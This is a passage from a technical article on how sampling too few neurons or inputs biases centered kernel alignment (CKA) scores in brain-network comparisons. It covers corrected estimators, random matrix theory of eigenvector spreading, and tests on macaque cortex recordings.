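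The true value is 1/γ, so the expression in brackets is the inflation. CKA divides by the square roots of two self-terms, which leads to the approximation that Chun and colleagues give for input-corrected CKA:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{CKA}}_S\right]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_A-1}{N_A}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma_B-1}{N_B}\right)}}$$

The approximation assumes that all neurons have the same variance, which experimenters can ensure by dividing each neuron's responses by their standard deviation. Without this step, the bias is usually worse. For example, if half of the neurons in a population never respond, γ becomes 2γ in the formula because half of the recorded neurons contribute nothing.

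It also assumes that the HSIC estimates vary little, so that the average of the ratio is close to the ratio of the averages. Two neurons are too few for this to hold. Averaging CKA over every possible pair of samples from the imaginary region gives 0.73, not 0.67.

### How much of the score disappears

The bias multiplies the true CKA, so strongly and weakly aligned systems lose the same proportion of their score. With two samples of 200 neurons each from a population with γ = 300, each self-term is too large by a factor of 1 + 299/200, or about 2.5, and a true CKA of 1 becomes about 0.40. If the experimenter observes one side completely, only the other side's self-term is too large, and the score is 1/√2.5, or about 0.63.

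| γ of each population | Neurons sampled | Score when both sides are samples | Score when one side is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The true CKA is 1 in every row. When both sides are samples, raising the average score to 0.95 takes about 19 times as many neurons as the population has dimensions. When γ is 300, that is about 5,700 neurons from each side, far more than the roughly 1,000 electrodes per monkey in the dataset Chun and colleagues analyze.

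They checked the formula on simulated data. Each input was a list of 300 independent Gaussian numbers, and each neuron's response was a random weighted sum of them. Both systems drew their weights from the same distribution, so the true CKA was 1 and γ was 300. The input-corrected score fell with fewer neurons or more dimensions, in line with the formula.

The loss occurs even though sampling single neurons at random doesn't distort the estimated distances between activity patterns on average, as Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show. The entries of the Gram matrix are also correct on average, but each has a random error. The errors of A and B are independent, so they tend to cancel in the numerator, while the self-terms in the denominator square each error, which always adds to the total. Kang and colleagues trace the loss to eigenvector delocalization, in which each sampled eigenvector spreads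 over many population eigenvectors.

### Skipping the matching pairs

The remedy resembles the one for inputs. Song's estimator never uses the same input twice in one product, and Chun and colleagues extend this rule to neurons. Xiong and colleagues write the resulting self-term in a particularly simple form:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_{C}(X)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S\left(x_nx_n^\top,\;x_mx_m^\top\right)$$

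The column x_n holds the responses of neuron n, and x_n x_nᵀ is the Gram matrix of that neuron alone. Song's estimator compares two different neurons at a time and averages over all such pairs.

A laboratory with 1,000 neurons would have nearly a million ordered pairs to work through. It is quicker to compute the sum over all pairs at once and subtract the pairs that match a neuron with itself:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_{C}(X)=\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(XX^\top,XX^\top)-\sum_{n}\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(x_nx_n^\top,x_nx_n^\top)}{N(N-1)}$$

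This needs only one small extra calculation per neuron. Input-and-neuron-corrected CKA puts the new self-terms under the square root and keeps Song's estimator for the numerator, provided that the two systems have separately drawn neurons:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CKA}}_C=\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_S(XX^\top,YY^\top)/(N_AN_B)}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_C(X)\;\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_C(Y)}}$$

The numbers of neurons no longer cancel, so anyone who adapts existing CKA code has to include them. The formula doesn't require the population's γ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

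In the simulation, the new estimator stayed close to the true value of 1 even with few neurons.

#### The error that remains

Although all three HSIC estimates are now unbiased, their ratio is still biased. When a laboratory records two neurons from the imaginary region, the only pair left after the correction contributes 1 if the neurons are of the same kind and 0 if they aren't. The average across laboratories is the correct value, 0.5, but half of them would get a self-term of 0 and be unable to compute CKA.

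With more neurons the problem is milder. Let h be the estimated numerator and s_A and s_B the estimated self-terms, each divided by its true value so that all three average 1. Chun and colleagues expand the ratio to second order, which gives a relative bias of about

$$\tfrac38\left[\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)\right]+\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)-\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{Cov}(h,s_A)+\mathrm{Cov}(h,s_B)\right]$$

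The variances raise the score, because dividing by a self-term that is 10% too small increases it more than dividing by one that is 10% too large decreases it. The last two terms usually lower the score, because a sample of images that inflates the numerator also tends to inflate the self-terms.

All of these terms shrink in proportion to 1/P + 1/N, the same rate as the uncorrected bias. The new estimator's advantage therefore depends on how large the remaining error is in practice. Chun and colleagues found that this error was much smaller than the error from neuron sampling in both simulated and real data.

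Repeating the experiment can reduce the remaining bias. If m laboratories each record different neurons with different images, they can average their HSIC estimates and then divide once, as Nguyen and colleagues do with batches. The bias then falls in proportion to 1/m. In the imaginary region, the result approaches 0.5/0.5 = 1 as the number of laboratories grows. Averaging wouldn't fix input-corrected CKA, because the same bias inflates the self-terms in every laboratory.

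### Recordings from monkey cortex

For a test on real neurons, Chun and colleagues used a dataset from Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), described in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*. It contains recordings from two macaques at three stages of visual processing. Neurons in V1 act as simple filters, while responses in V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT) depend more on what the image shows. The electrodes sit on small implanted grids, 15 of them according to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, which uses the same recordings. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, with 200 milliseconds of gray screen between photographs.

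The monkeys saw 22,248 photographs once each, 12 for every one of 1,854 kinds of object, and another 100 photographs 30 times each.

#### Two halves of one region

Chun and colleagues first compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same animal, so the true CKA should be 1 on average. They used 2,000 images, enough to make the plug-in and input-corrected scores nearly identical. Both scores were far too low and rose steadily as the sets of electrodes grew. The input-and-neuron-corrected score was close to 1 even for very small sets.

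This is good evidence that the correction works on real responses, including ones that violate the assumptions behind the bias formula. But the test is fairly easy. Both sets come from the same few grids, so they sample only the cells those grids can reach, not the whole region. They were also recorded at the same time, so any fluctuation that spreads across the region would appear in both sets as if it were part of the representation.

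#### Two animals, and animals against networks

Comparing the same region in the two monkeys gave corrected scores of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, and these scores stayed about the same over a range of sample sizes. Scores from the other two estimators varied with the number of electrodes used.

Chun and colleagues conclude that V1 is relatively conserved between individuals and that similarity decreases along the visual pathway. The order of the three regions seems reliable, but it is less clear how much of the decline reflects real differences between the animals' brains, because surgeons can't place the grids over exactly matching cells in two animals. Shared fluctuations also matter, because they inflate each animal's self-term without adding to the numerator, and IT varies more between presentations than the other two regions do.

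The comparison with artificial networks used 1,000 images and the same two image classifiers that Murphy and colleagues tested, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. All three estimators gave the familiar pattern in which V1 is most like the early layers and IT most like the late ones. Their similarity scores differed little for V1 but a lot for V4 and IT, where the plug-in and input-corrected scores were still rising as electrodes were added, up to the full number available.

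Relative to the similarity between the two monkeys, the networks matched all three brain regions about equally well. The best network layer matched V1 better than the best layer matched IT, but the similarity between the monkeys fell by about the same factor from V1 to IT. The lower IT score alone is therefore not evidence that the networks model object recognition worse than early vision. Comparing the networks with the monkeys in this way requires corrected scores, because the uncorrected network and monkey-to-monkey scores would both depend on the number of electrodes.

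### When both tables share neurons

So far the two systems have had separate neurons, so only the self-terms could pair a neuron with itself. The numerator also contains such pairs if both tables come from the same neurons, as when an experimenter tests whether a region responds the same way each time the monkey sees a set of images. The input-and-neuron-corrected estimator then leaves these pairs out of the numerator too.

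Chun and colleagues compared every pair of the 30 presentations of the 100 repeated images. Of the three scores, only the corrected one didn't depend on the number of electrodes. Similarity between presentations was significantly higher in V1 and V4 than in IT, which they attribute to greater variability in IT.

If each neuron's response varies independently of the others', this noise adds to the neuron's own variance but not, on average, to its covariance with any other neuron. A formula that leaves out each neuron's pairing with itself therefore leaves out the noise too, and Xiong and colleagues prove that independent noise does not bias the HSIC estimates even when each image appears only once. A corrected score below 1 thus points to fluctuations that many neurons share, or to responses that changed over the days of recording. Papale and colleagues found shared fluctuations in the recordings,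 strongest between neurons that respond to similar things.

#### A conclusion that changes

Researchers can also use CKA to study whether a region separates one category of objects from another. The two tables again share neurons but contain different images, so their usual rows, one per image, cannot be paired. Chun and colleagues transpose the tables so that each row is a neuron and each column is an image. CKA then measures whether the neurons vary together in the same way for both categories, such as two kinds of animal. A high score means that the region treats the categories alike, and a low score suggests that it separates them.

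Transposing the tables also swaps the two biases. Song's correction now accounts for the number of neurons, and the remaining error comes from having few images in each category. With 12 images per category and a participation ratio of 10, two categories with a true CKA of 1 would score about 0.57 and appear clearly separated.

The macaque data contained many cases of this kind. With Song's correction alone, V1 appeared to distinguish object categories, but with both corrections its scores were close to 1 for every pair, as expected of a region that responds to edges and other simple features. In IT, pairs of artificial objects also seemed well separated until the second correction raised their scores to nearly 1. The corrected scores still generally fell from V1 through V4 to IT, and they fell faster for pairs of natural objects than for pairs of artificial ones.

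Chun and colleagues take the V1 result to mean that the region doesn't encode semantic information. This may be slightly too strong, because CKA gives most weight to the largest patterns of response, so a score can be near 1 despite small differences that a classifier could detect. But the low uncorrected scores were not evidence of separation in V1.

### What a score of zero for random tables proves

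Murphy and colleagues had already warned that CKA depends on the number of neurons, and they recommended Song's correction. In their experiment with random tables, input-corrected CKA stayed near zero regardless of the number of columns. They concluded that the correction had removed the dependence on that number, and they used it to compare brain areas of very different sizes.

Chun and colleagues accept the result but reject the conclusion. Sampling too few neurons multiplies the true CKA by a factor below 1. Unrelated tables have a true CKA of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any factor, so the experiment couldn't have detected the bias. The plug-in score of two random tables also goes to zero if the number of neurons stays fixed and the number of inputs grows without limit. Song's estimator returns zero because it estimates the score for unlimited inputs.

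This objection seems right, and a small change to the experiment would have shown it. Two samples of 200 neurons from the same population with γ = 300 score about 0.40 after Song's correction, and the score rises with each added neuron.

Xiong and colleagues show that the same score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the inputs or the neurons are the sample. Two random tables with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons each have a plug-in score of 0.50. Murphy and colleagues, who treat the inputs as the sample, consider this 0.50 too high. But suppose the experimenter cares only about these 1,024 inputs and treats the neurons as the sample. As the number of neurons grows, random responses to different inputs become closer to perpendicular, until both systems represent every input as equally different from every other. Both Gram matrices then have the same shape, so the population value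 is 1 and the score of 0.50 is too low.

The dispute matters for the brain imaging results. If V1 (997 voxels) and the left fusiform face area (112 voxels) both had a γ of 50 and matched a fully observed network layer equally well, the face area's input-corrected score would be about 15% lower than V1's. This estimate is rough because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons and isn't a random draw from them.

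The MEG recordings showed no alignment with either network, and a second correction probably wouldn't change that, because it would only multiply a score of zero. With 39 sensors and a γ of 50, a real match would keep about two-thirds of its score, so a shortage of sensors alone wouldn't explain the lack of alignment.

### Two opposite errors in one score

Plug-in CKA suffers from both shortages at once. Chun and colleagues work out its average in an appendix, allowing for neurons and inputs with responses of different sizes. The result is much simpler if all inputs evoke responses of the same overall size, all neurons have the same variance, both systems have the same γ and N, and P and N are large. Writing c for the population CKA,

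$$\mathbb{E}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{CKA}}_{\text{plug-in}}\right]\approx\frac{c+\dfrac{\gamma}{P}}{1+\dfrac{\gamma}{P}+\dfrac{\gamma}{N}}$$

The γ/P terms come from inputs paired with themselves, which happens in both the numerator and the self-terms, so too few inputs push the score up. The γ/N term comes from neurons paired with themselves, which happens only in the self-terms, so too few neurons push the score down.

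Some rearranging shows where the score ends up. With q = P/N and w = γ/P + γ/N, the same expression is

$$\frac{c+w\cdot\dfrac{1}{1+q}}{1+w}$$

This is a weighted average of the true CKA and 1/(1 + q), the score of pure noise with the same numbers of inputs and neurons. The noise score gets more weight as the data become scarcer relative to γ.

The table below shows what happens when an experimenter with 200 neurons on each side adds more and more images, if γ is 100.

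| Images | True CKA 0 | True CKA 0.5 | True CKA 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The middle column is the most misleading. The score is too high with 100 images, exactly right with 200, and then increasingly wrong as more images are added. It levels off at about 0.33, and an experimenter might well assume that it has converged on the true value.

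The two errors cancel when q = (1 − c)/c. This means as many inputs as neurons for a true CKA of 0.5, and nine neurons per input for a true CKA of 0.9. An experimenter can't choose this ratio without already knowing c. In the row with 200 images, Song's correction removes only the upward error, which moves the score from 0.50 to 0.33, farther from the true value.

The value of q also determines which error dominates in each field. For electrode recordings, the noise score is often below 0.1, which makes nearly every real similarity look weaker than it is. For brain imaging, it is usually above 0.5, so weak similarities look strong. A plug-in score of 0.4 may therefore come from closely matching representations in electrode recordings, but from unrelated ones in brain imaging.

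## What neuron sampling does to eigenvalues and eigenvectors

An experimenter can use the bias formula to calculate how much having too few neurons will lower a score, but not to identify which response patterns were measured inaccurately. For example, responses in a region of visual cortex might differ strongly between animals and tools but only weakly between brown dogs and gray dogs. A recording of thirty neurons could capture the strong distinction well and the weak one hardly at all.

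Kang and colleagues calculate these errors for each pattern using random matrix theory, which predicts the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices. They attribute the low scores mainly to errors in the eigenvectors, while Chun and colleagues attribute them to a denominator that pairs each neuron with itself. For most recordings, the two explanations describe the same loss in score.

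### CKA as a weighted sum of overlaps

The spectral form of CKA is easier to read if each eigenvalue is divided by the overall size of its own spectrum:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,a}\alpha_i\,\beta_a\,\langle u_i,w_a\rangle^2,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}},\qquad \beta_a=\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}$$

The weights α_i and β_a are the relative strengths of pattern i in one representation and pattern a in the other. The squares of each set of weights add up to 1, and so do the overlaps of one u_i with all the w_a. In the cats and dogs example, network A has weights of 0.97 for species and 0.24 for color, and network B has 0.24 for species and 0.97 for color.

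A few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues usually dominate the sum. Kang and colleagues assume a power-law spectrum, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i raised to a negative exponent. If the exponent is −1.2 and we compare the representation with itself, the first eigenvector contributes 72% of the score and the first three contribute 91%.

### Recorded neurons as random mixtures

To make the problem solvable, Kang and colleagues treat each recorded neuron as a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the population. If X_full is the complete table of responses to P inputs, the recorded table is

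$$X=X_{\text{full}}R,\qquad R_{kn}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac1N\right)$$

where R has one row for each neuron in the population and one column for each recorded neuron. Let K be the complete Gram matrix, with eigenvalues λ_j and eigenvectors u_j. A hat marks the corresponding quantities from the recording.

Rotating a table of independent Gaussian numbers gives another such table. We can therefore describe everything in terms of the population's own eigenvectors, and the entry of K̂ in row i and column j becomes

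$$\hat K_{ij}=\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}\;W_{ij}$$

W_ij is an average of N products of standard normal numbers. Its mean is 1 on the diagonal and 0 off the diagonal, where its variance is 1/N. These off-diagonal errors mix the eigenvectors. The total number of neurons in the brain region no longer appears in the formula, so 100 neurons from a region of a million work as well as 100 from a region of a billion with the same spectrum.

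A real electrode records one neuron, or a few near its tip, rather than a blend of the whole region. Treating the recording as a blend is a reasonable approximation if most neurons respond to a mixture of many patterns. The approximation also assumes that every part of the population is equally likely to be sampled. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the Gram matrix of uniformly sampled neurons converges to that of the full population, up to scale, but that biased sampling converges to a differently weighted matrix. In a brain region where neurons with similar responses are grouped together, electrodes in one small patch overrepresent some kinds of response. Neither adding electrodes to that patch nor applying random matrix theory corrects this error.

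### The eigenvalues spread out

Mathematicians study the spectrum of K̂ through its resolvent, the matrix

$$G(z)=(z-\hat K)^{-1}=\sum_i\frac{\hat u_i\hat u_i^\top}{z-\hat\lambda_i}$$

where z is a complex number of our choosing. When z is close to one of the sample eigenvalues, the corresponding term becomes very large, so moving z along the number line reveals where the eigenvalues lie. Let g(z) be the average diagonal entry of G(z). For large P and N, it hardly varies from one random sample to the next, and it satisfies

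$$g(z)=\frac1P\sum_j\frac{1}{z-t(z)\,\lambda_j},\qquad t(z)=1-q+q\,z\,g(z)$$

If t(z) were 1, this would be the average for the population's own Gram matrix. Sampling multiplies every population eigenvalue by the same factor t(z), which depends on z and approaches 1 as q = P/N goes to zero. Since g appears on both sides, we usually have to solve the equation numerically. The density of sample eigenvalues at a point λ is then the imaginary part of g just below λ in the complex plane, divided by π.

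Marchenko and Pastur solved the case of equal population eigenvalues in 1967. Suppose that an experimenter shows 200 photographs and records 50 neurons, so q = 4, and that all population eigenvalues are 1, ignoring the one dimension that centering removes. The responses of 50 neurons span at most 50 dimensions, so 150 sample eigenvalues are zero. The other 50 spread out between (1 − √q)² = 1 and (1 + √q)² = 9. In the sample, some patterns look strong, some weak and some absent, although all 200 are equally strong in the population.

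Kang and colleagues treat each sample eigenvalue as fixed because its scatter between recordings shrinks as P and N grow together. With few neurons, the scatter isn't negligible. A leading eigenvalue that is much larger than the rest varies by about √(2/N) of its value between recordings, which is 32% for 20 neurons.

### How far each eigenvector spreads

The resolvent also contains the eigenvectors. Multiplying it on both sides by a population eigenvector u_j gives

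$$u_j^\top G(z)\,u_j=\sum_i\frac{\langle\hat u_i,u_j\rangle^2}{z-\hat\lambda_i}\approx\frac{1}{z-t(z)\,\lambda_j}$$

Near a sample eigenvalue, the imaginary part picks out the overlaps of u_j with the sample eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie close by. Dividing by the density of eigenvalues at that point gives their average. Ledoit and Péché (2009), in *Eigenvectors of some large sample covariance matrix ensembles*, used functionals of this kind to relate sample eigenvectors to population eigenvectors, and their result leads to the self-overlap

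$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E\,\langle\hat u_i,u_j\rangle^2\approx\frac1N\cdot\frac{\hat\lambda_i\,\lambda_j}{\left|\hat\lambda_i-t(\hat\lambda_i)\,\lambda_j\right|^2}$$

If the denominator is small for one population eigenvector and large for all others, the sample eigenvector points almost entirely along that one. But where sample eigenvalues are dense, t is a complex number whose imaginary part grows with their density. This keeps the denominator away from zero, so each sample eigenvector in that part of the spectrum spreads over many population eigenvectors, which is called eigenvector delocalization.

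The formula gives an average overlap. Kang and colleagues warn that individual overlaps vary between recordings even when P is very large, which makes eigenvectors harder to work with than eigenvalues.

#### One strong pattern in a uniform background

The simplest useful example has one population eigenvalue s, the spike, and a background in which all the others are 1. For large P the spike barely affects the average g, so g = 1/(z − t) and

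$$t=1-q+\frac{q\,z}{z-t}$$

An isolated sample eigenvalue appears where the spike's own denominator, z − ts, is zero. Putting t = z/s into the equation gives its position:

$$\hat s=s\left(1+\frac{q}{s-1}\right)$$

The sample eigenvalue ŝ is larger than the true eigenvalue s. As s decreases to 1 + √q, ŝ decreases to (1 + √q)², the upper edge of the background. A weaker spike has no isolated sample eigenvalue, and the top sample eigenvector contains almost no information about it. Their squared overlap is of order 1/P, about the same as for a random direction. The abrupt change at s = 1 + √q is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

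Above the threshold, the squared overlap comes from the strength of the resolvent's singularity at ŝ:

$$\langle\hat u,u\rangle^2\approx\frac{1-\dfrac{q}{(s-1)^2}}{1+\dfrac{q}{s-1}}$$

With 200 photographs and 50 neurons, the threshold is 3 and the upper edge of the background is 9.

| True eigenvalue of the spike | Top sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
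| 5 | 10 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 0.82 |

Even for a pattern five times as strong as any other, the sample eigenvector lies about 52 degrees from the true one, and the sample eigenvalue is twice as large as it should be. The experimenter would need about 575 neurons to raise the squared overlap between the two eigenvectors to 0.9 with the same photographs. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 2.5, two and a half times the background, would be invisible with 50 neurons.

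#### Comparing two sampled systems

CKA needs the overlaps between the eigenvectors of two different systems, and both may be samples. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, considered two independent samples of one population, such as the correlations between stock returns in two separate periods. Kang and colleagues extend their derivation to two different populations and obtain

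$$\mathbb E\,\langle\hat u_i,\hat w_a\rangle^2\approx\sum_{j,b}Q^{A}_{ij}\,\langle u_j,w_b\rangle^2\,Q^{B}_{ab}$$

A's sample eigenvector spreads over A's population eigenvectors, and B's sample eigenvector spreads over B's. The two sets of population eigenvectors also overlap with each other. These three factors can be multiplied and the products added, like probabilities, because the two sampling errors are independent and each resolvent is, on average, diagonal in its own population's eigenvectors. If B is an artificial network with every neuron observed, its sample and population eigenvectors are the same, so the factor for B's sampling error disappears.

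In the example with s = 5, if two laboratories each recorded a different set of 50 neurons from the same region, their top eigenvectors would have a squared overlap of only about 0.375 × 0.375, or 0.14. The laboratories could easily conclude that they had recorded from different regions.

Bun and colleagues show that one can predict the overlap between two samples of the same population from the measured eigenvalues, without knowing the population's. According to a longer review, *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), a statistically significant deviation from the predicted overlap is evidence that the two populations differ. The two laboratories could test for such a deviation before drawing any conclusion from the 0.14.

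### How many eigenvectors a recording can resolve

The eigenvalues of brain recordings usually fall gradually rather than forming one spike above a flat background, so each eigenvector can mix with others that have similar eigenvalues. Kang and colleagues calculated that, for a power-law spectrum, the first few sample eigenvectors stay close to the true ones and the overlap drops quickly after that. The number of eigenvectors that a recording resolves grows roughly as √N, so resolving twice as many takes about four times as many neurons.

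A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. When a small error changes a matrix, the i-th eigenvector picks up a component along the j-th that equals the off-diagonal error divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues. The error here is √(λ_iλ_j) W_ij, and W_ij has variance 1/N, so the average squared leakage is

$$Q_{ij}\approx\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}$$

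The general self-overlap formula reduces to the same expression when q is small and t is close to 1. For a power law λ_i = i^(−b), the gap between neighbors is about bλ_i/i. The leakage from one eigenvector to the next is therefore about

$$\frac{i^2}{b^2N}$$

It stays small as long as i is well below √N. For larger i, the eigenvalues are too close together to distinguish with N neurons.

For eigenvalues i^(−1.2), 200 inputs and 30 neurons, the approximation gives a total leakage to all other eigenvectors of 0.14 for the first eigenvector, 0.42 for the second and 0.85 for the third. The approximation is no longer reliable at such large values, but it still indicates that the recording captures the first eigenvector well, the second partly and the third hardly at all. A thousand neurons would resolve about a dozen eigenvectors.

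Kang and colleagues calculated how many population eigenvectors each sample eigenvector spreads over, again for the power −1.2. With the number of neurons fixed, adding inputs had only a marginal effect on the leading eigenvectors. Recording more neurons made more of them stay close to a single population eigenvector.

Most of the leakage goes to eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. Loukas (2017) points out in *The spectral leaking phenomenon in principal component estimation* that recovering every eigenvector exactly takes roughly as many samples as there are dimensions, but that far fewer are enough if some mixing between eigenvectors with close eigenvalues is acceptable. CKA tolerates such mixing fairly well because it gives similar weights to patterns with similar eigenvalues.

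### Wrong eigenvectors or inflated self-terms

The numerator of CKA is right on average when the two systems' neurons are drawn separately. Kang and colleagues say this too, and add that the changes in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors offset each other in the numerator. This raises the question of how wrong eigenvectors can explain the low score.

In the example with s = 5, suppose that a fully observed network has the spike as its only pattern. The top sample eigenvector has an overlap of 0.375 with the spike and an eigenvalue of 10 instead of 5, so it contributes 3.75 to the numerator. The remaining sample eigenvectors each contain a little of the spike and together contribute another 1.25, so the total is 5, as in the population. But with 200 inputs, the denominator, which is the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, rises from 15.0 in the population to about 32.6 in the sample,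 so the score falls from 0.33 to 0.15.

We can calculate the inflation directly. With Gaussian mixing, two different recorded neurons contribute Σλ² to the self-term on average, and a neuron paired with itself contributes (Σλ)² + 2Σλ². Only one pair in N is of the second kind, so

$$\mathbb E\sum_i\hat\lambda_i^2=\left(1-\frac1N\right)\sum_i\lambda_i^2+\frac1N\left[\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i^2\right]=\left(1+\frac{\gamma+1}{N}\right)\sum_i\lambda_i^2$$

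If the other side is complete, the score is approximately

$$\mathbb E\,[\widehat{\mathrm{CKA}}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\gamma+1}{N}}}$$

The formula for neurons of equal variance has γ − 1 in place of γ + 1. Random mixtures have unequal variances, which raise the self-term by 2/N. The difference hardly matters when γ is large.

This calculation doesn't mention eigenvectors at all. To find their share of the loss, keep the population's eigenvalues, replace only the eigenvectors with sampled ones, and compare the result with the original population. The overlaps of each eigenvector add up to 1, so the score is

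$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_jQ_{ij}}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2Q_{ij}}{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\approx1-\frac{\gamma-1}{2N}$$

The last step uses the leakage formula, in which the squared gap between eigenvalues appears in the denominator and cancels. Eigenvectors with close eigenvalues mix more than those with distant ones, but the same amount of mixing has a smaller effect.

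When N is large compared with γ, the full loss is about (γ + 1)/(2N). Errors in the eigenvectors account for a fraction (γ − 1)/(γ + 1) of it, or about five-sixths when γ = 10.8, and scatter in the eigenvalues accounts for the rest. This supports an earlier conference abstract in which Kang and colleagues stated that eigenvectors, not eigenvalues, drive the drop when the spectrum follows a power law. The total loss follows from the inflated self-terms, and the eigenvector calculation shows where in the spectrum it arises.

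The agreement depends on the population. If all eigenvalues are equal and the other system has the same Gram matrix, all directions are equivalent, so mixing the eigenvectors does not lower the score and the entire loss comes from the uneven sample eigenvalues. The imaginary brain region with species neurons and color neurons is another exception. Each neuron there carries only one pattern, so species and color remain the eigenvectors of any sample, but a small sample may contain too many neurons of one kind, which lowers the score without any delocalization. The self-term explanation covers all of these cases, while the eigenvector explanation applies only when neurons mix several patterns and the eigenvalues differ.

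### Why more inputs can lower the score

Kang and colleagues hold the inputs fixed, so γ in their theory is the participation ratio of the complete population on those P inputs. A larger set of photographs usually evokes more patterns, which raises γ and lowers the score if the number of neurons stays the same.

The table shows the effect for eigenvalues i^(−1.2), where i runs from 1 to P. The recording comes from a population identical to a fully observed system, so the true CKA is 1 in every case.

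| Inputs | γ on those inputs | Score with 30 neurons | Score with 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 10.8 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 14.6 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 17.4 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 22.6 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

If an experimenter with 30 neurons increased the number of photographs from 50 to 20,000, the score would drop by a tenth, with no change in the brain or the network. Using fewer photographs would be a poor remedy, because it raises the score by testing fewer of the distinctions the region makes.

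The score levels off at 0.75 only because these eigenvalues fall quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. If the power is −1 or closer to zero, the sum and γ both grow without limit as inputs are added. For a fixed number of neurons, the score then falls slowly toward zero. At a power of −1, 30 neurons would give a score of about 0.76 with 200 inputs and 0.55 with 20,000.

Real representations may well be in this range. *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex* measured the spectra of convolutional networks trained on various tasks. Between the channels of a layer, or within a single image location, the eigenvalues followed a power law with an exponent of −1 or steeper, similar to what other researchers had observed in visual cortex. When the analysis included all locations in the layer together, the decline could be much shallower. An exponent of −1.2 may therefore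 fit the spectrum for one way of counting neurons but be badly wrong for another, and the predicted loss changes with the exponent.

### Tests on networks and on cortex

Kang and colleagues tested the self-overlap formula on ResNet18, one of the image classifiers in the brain comparisons, using small photographs from CIFAR-10 as inputs. They reduced a layer's responses to N random mixtures and compared the leading eigenvectors with those of the full layer. The measured overlaps matched the predicted ones very closely. As N fell, fewer eigenvectors had an overlap near 1, and the CKA between the full layer and its sample, which would be 1 if sampling did not distort the representation, also fell.

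The test shows that a theory for infinitely large matrices also works for matrices of ordinary size with a realistic spectrum. It can't show that real neurons behave like random mixtures, because the experimenters did the mixing themselves.

In their conference abstract, Kang and colleagues then compared the same layer in two networks trained from different starting weights, treating one as a brain recording. With 50, 200, 350 and 500 images, the score fell below its true value as they used fewer neurons, and it fell further with more images, in line with the theory.

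They also used recordings of 168 neurons from macaque inferotemporal cortex, covering 3,200 images, and compared them with the last convolutional layer of WideResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. The measured scores agreed well with the predicted curves for 200, 1,600 and 3,000 images. This test is more persuasive than the tests on networks because the recordings have a real brain's spectrum. But it doesn't resolve the question of biased sampling, because a smaller set drawn from the 168 neurons has whatever bias the electrodes' positions introduced.

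### A ranking that reverses

If a shortage of neurons degrades weak patterns more than strong ones, it could favor the wrong model of the brain. Kang and colleagues constructed an example of this with an artificial "brain" and two models, all with the same power-law spectrum (exponent −1.2). Model 1 shared mainly the brain's three strongest patterns, and Model 2 mainly the next three. Model 2 scored higher when every neuron was included, but Model 1 scored higher with 200 inputs and 30 neurons.

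In this example, Kang and colleagues used a truncated form of canonical correlation analysis rather than CKA. Their score adds up the squared overlaps between the ten leading eigenvectors on each side and divides by ten. All these eigenvectors have equal weight, whatever their eigenvalues. Thirty neurons preserve the three strongest patterns better than the next three, whose eigenvectors fall partly outside the space spanned by the leading ten, so Model 2 loses more of its score.

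CKA protects against this reversal. When an experimenter compares two fully observed models with the same recording, both scores contain the same self-term for the brain, so its inflation lowers them by the same factor. The numerators are correct on average for both models because the larger sample eigenvalues make up for the misaligned eigenvectors. A ranking by CKA can still be wrong by chance in a single recording, especially with 30 neurons, but recording few neurons doesn't systematically favor models that match the strongest patterns.

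Neuron sampling can change which brain region a network appears to match best, since each region has its own γ. Suppose a network has a true CKA of 0.5 with a region where γ is 10 and 0.7 with a region where γ is 300. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the scores would be about 0.49 and 0.44, so the network would wrongly seem to match the first region better.

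## Inferring the full population's similarity from a sampled spectrum

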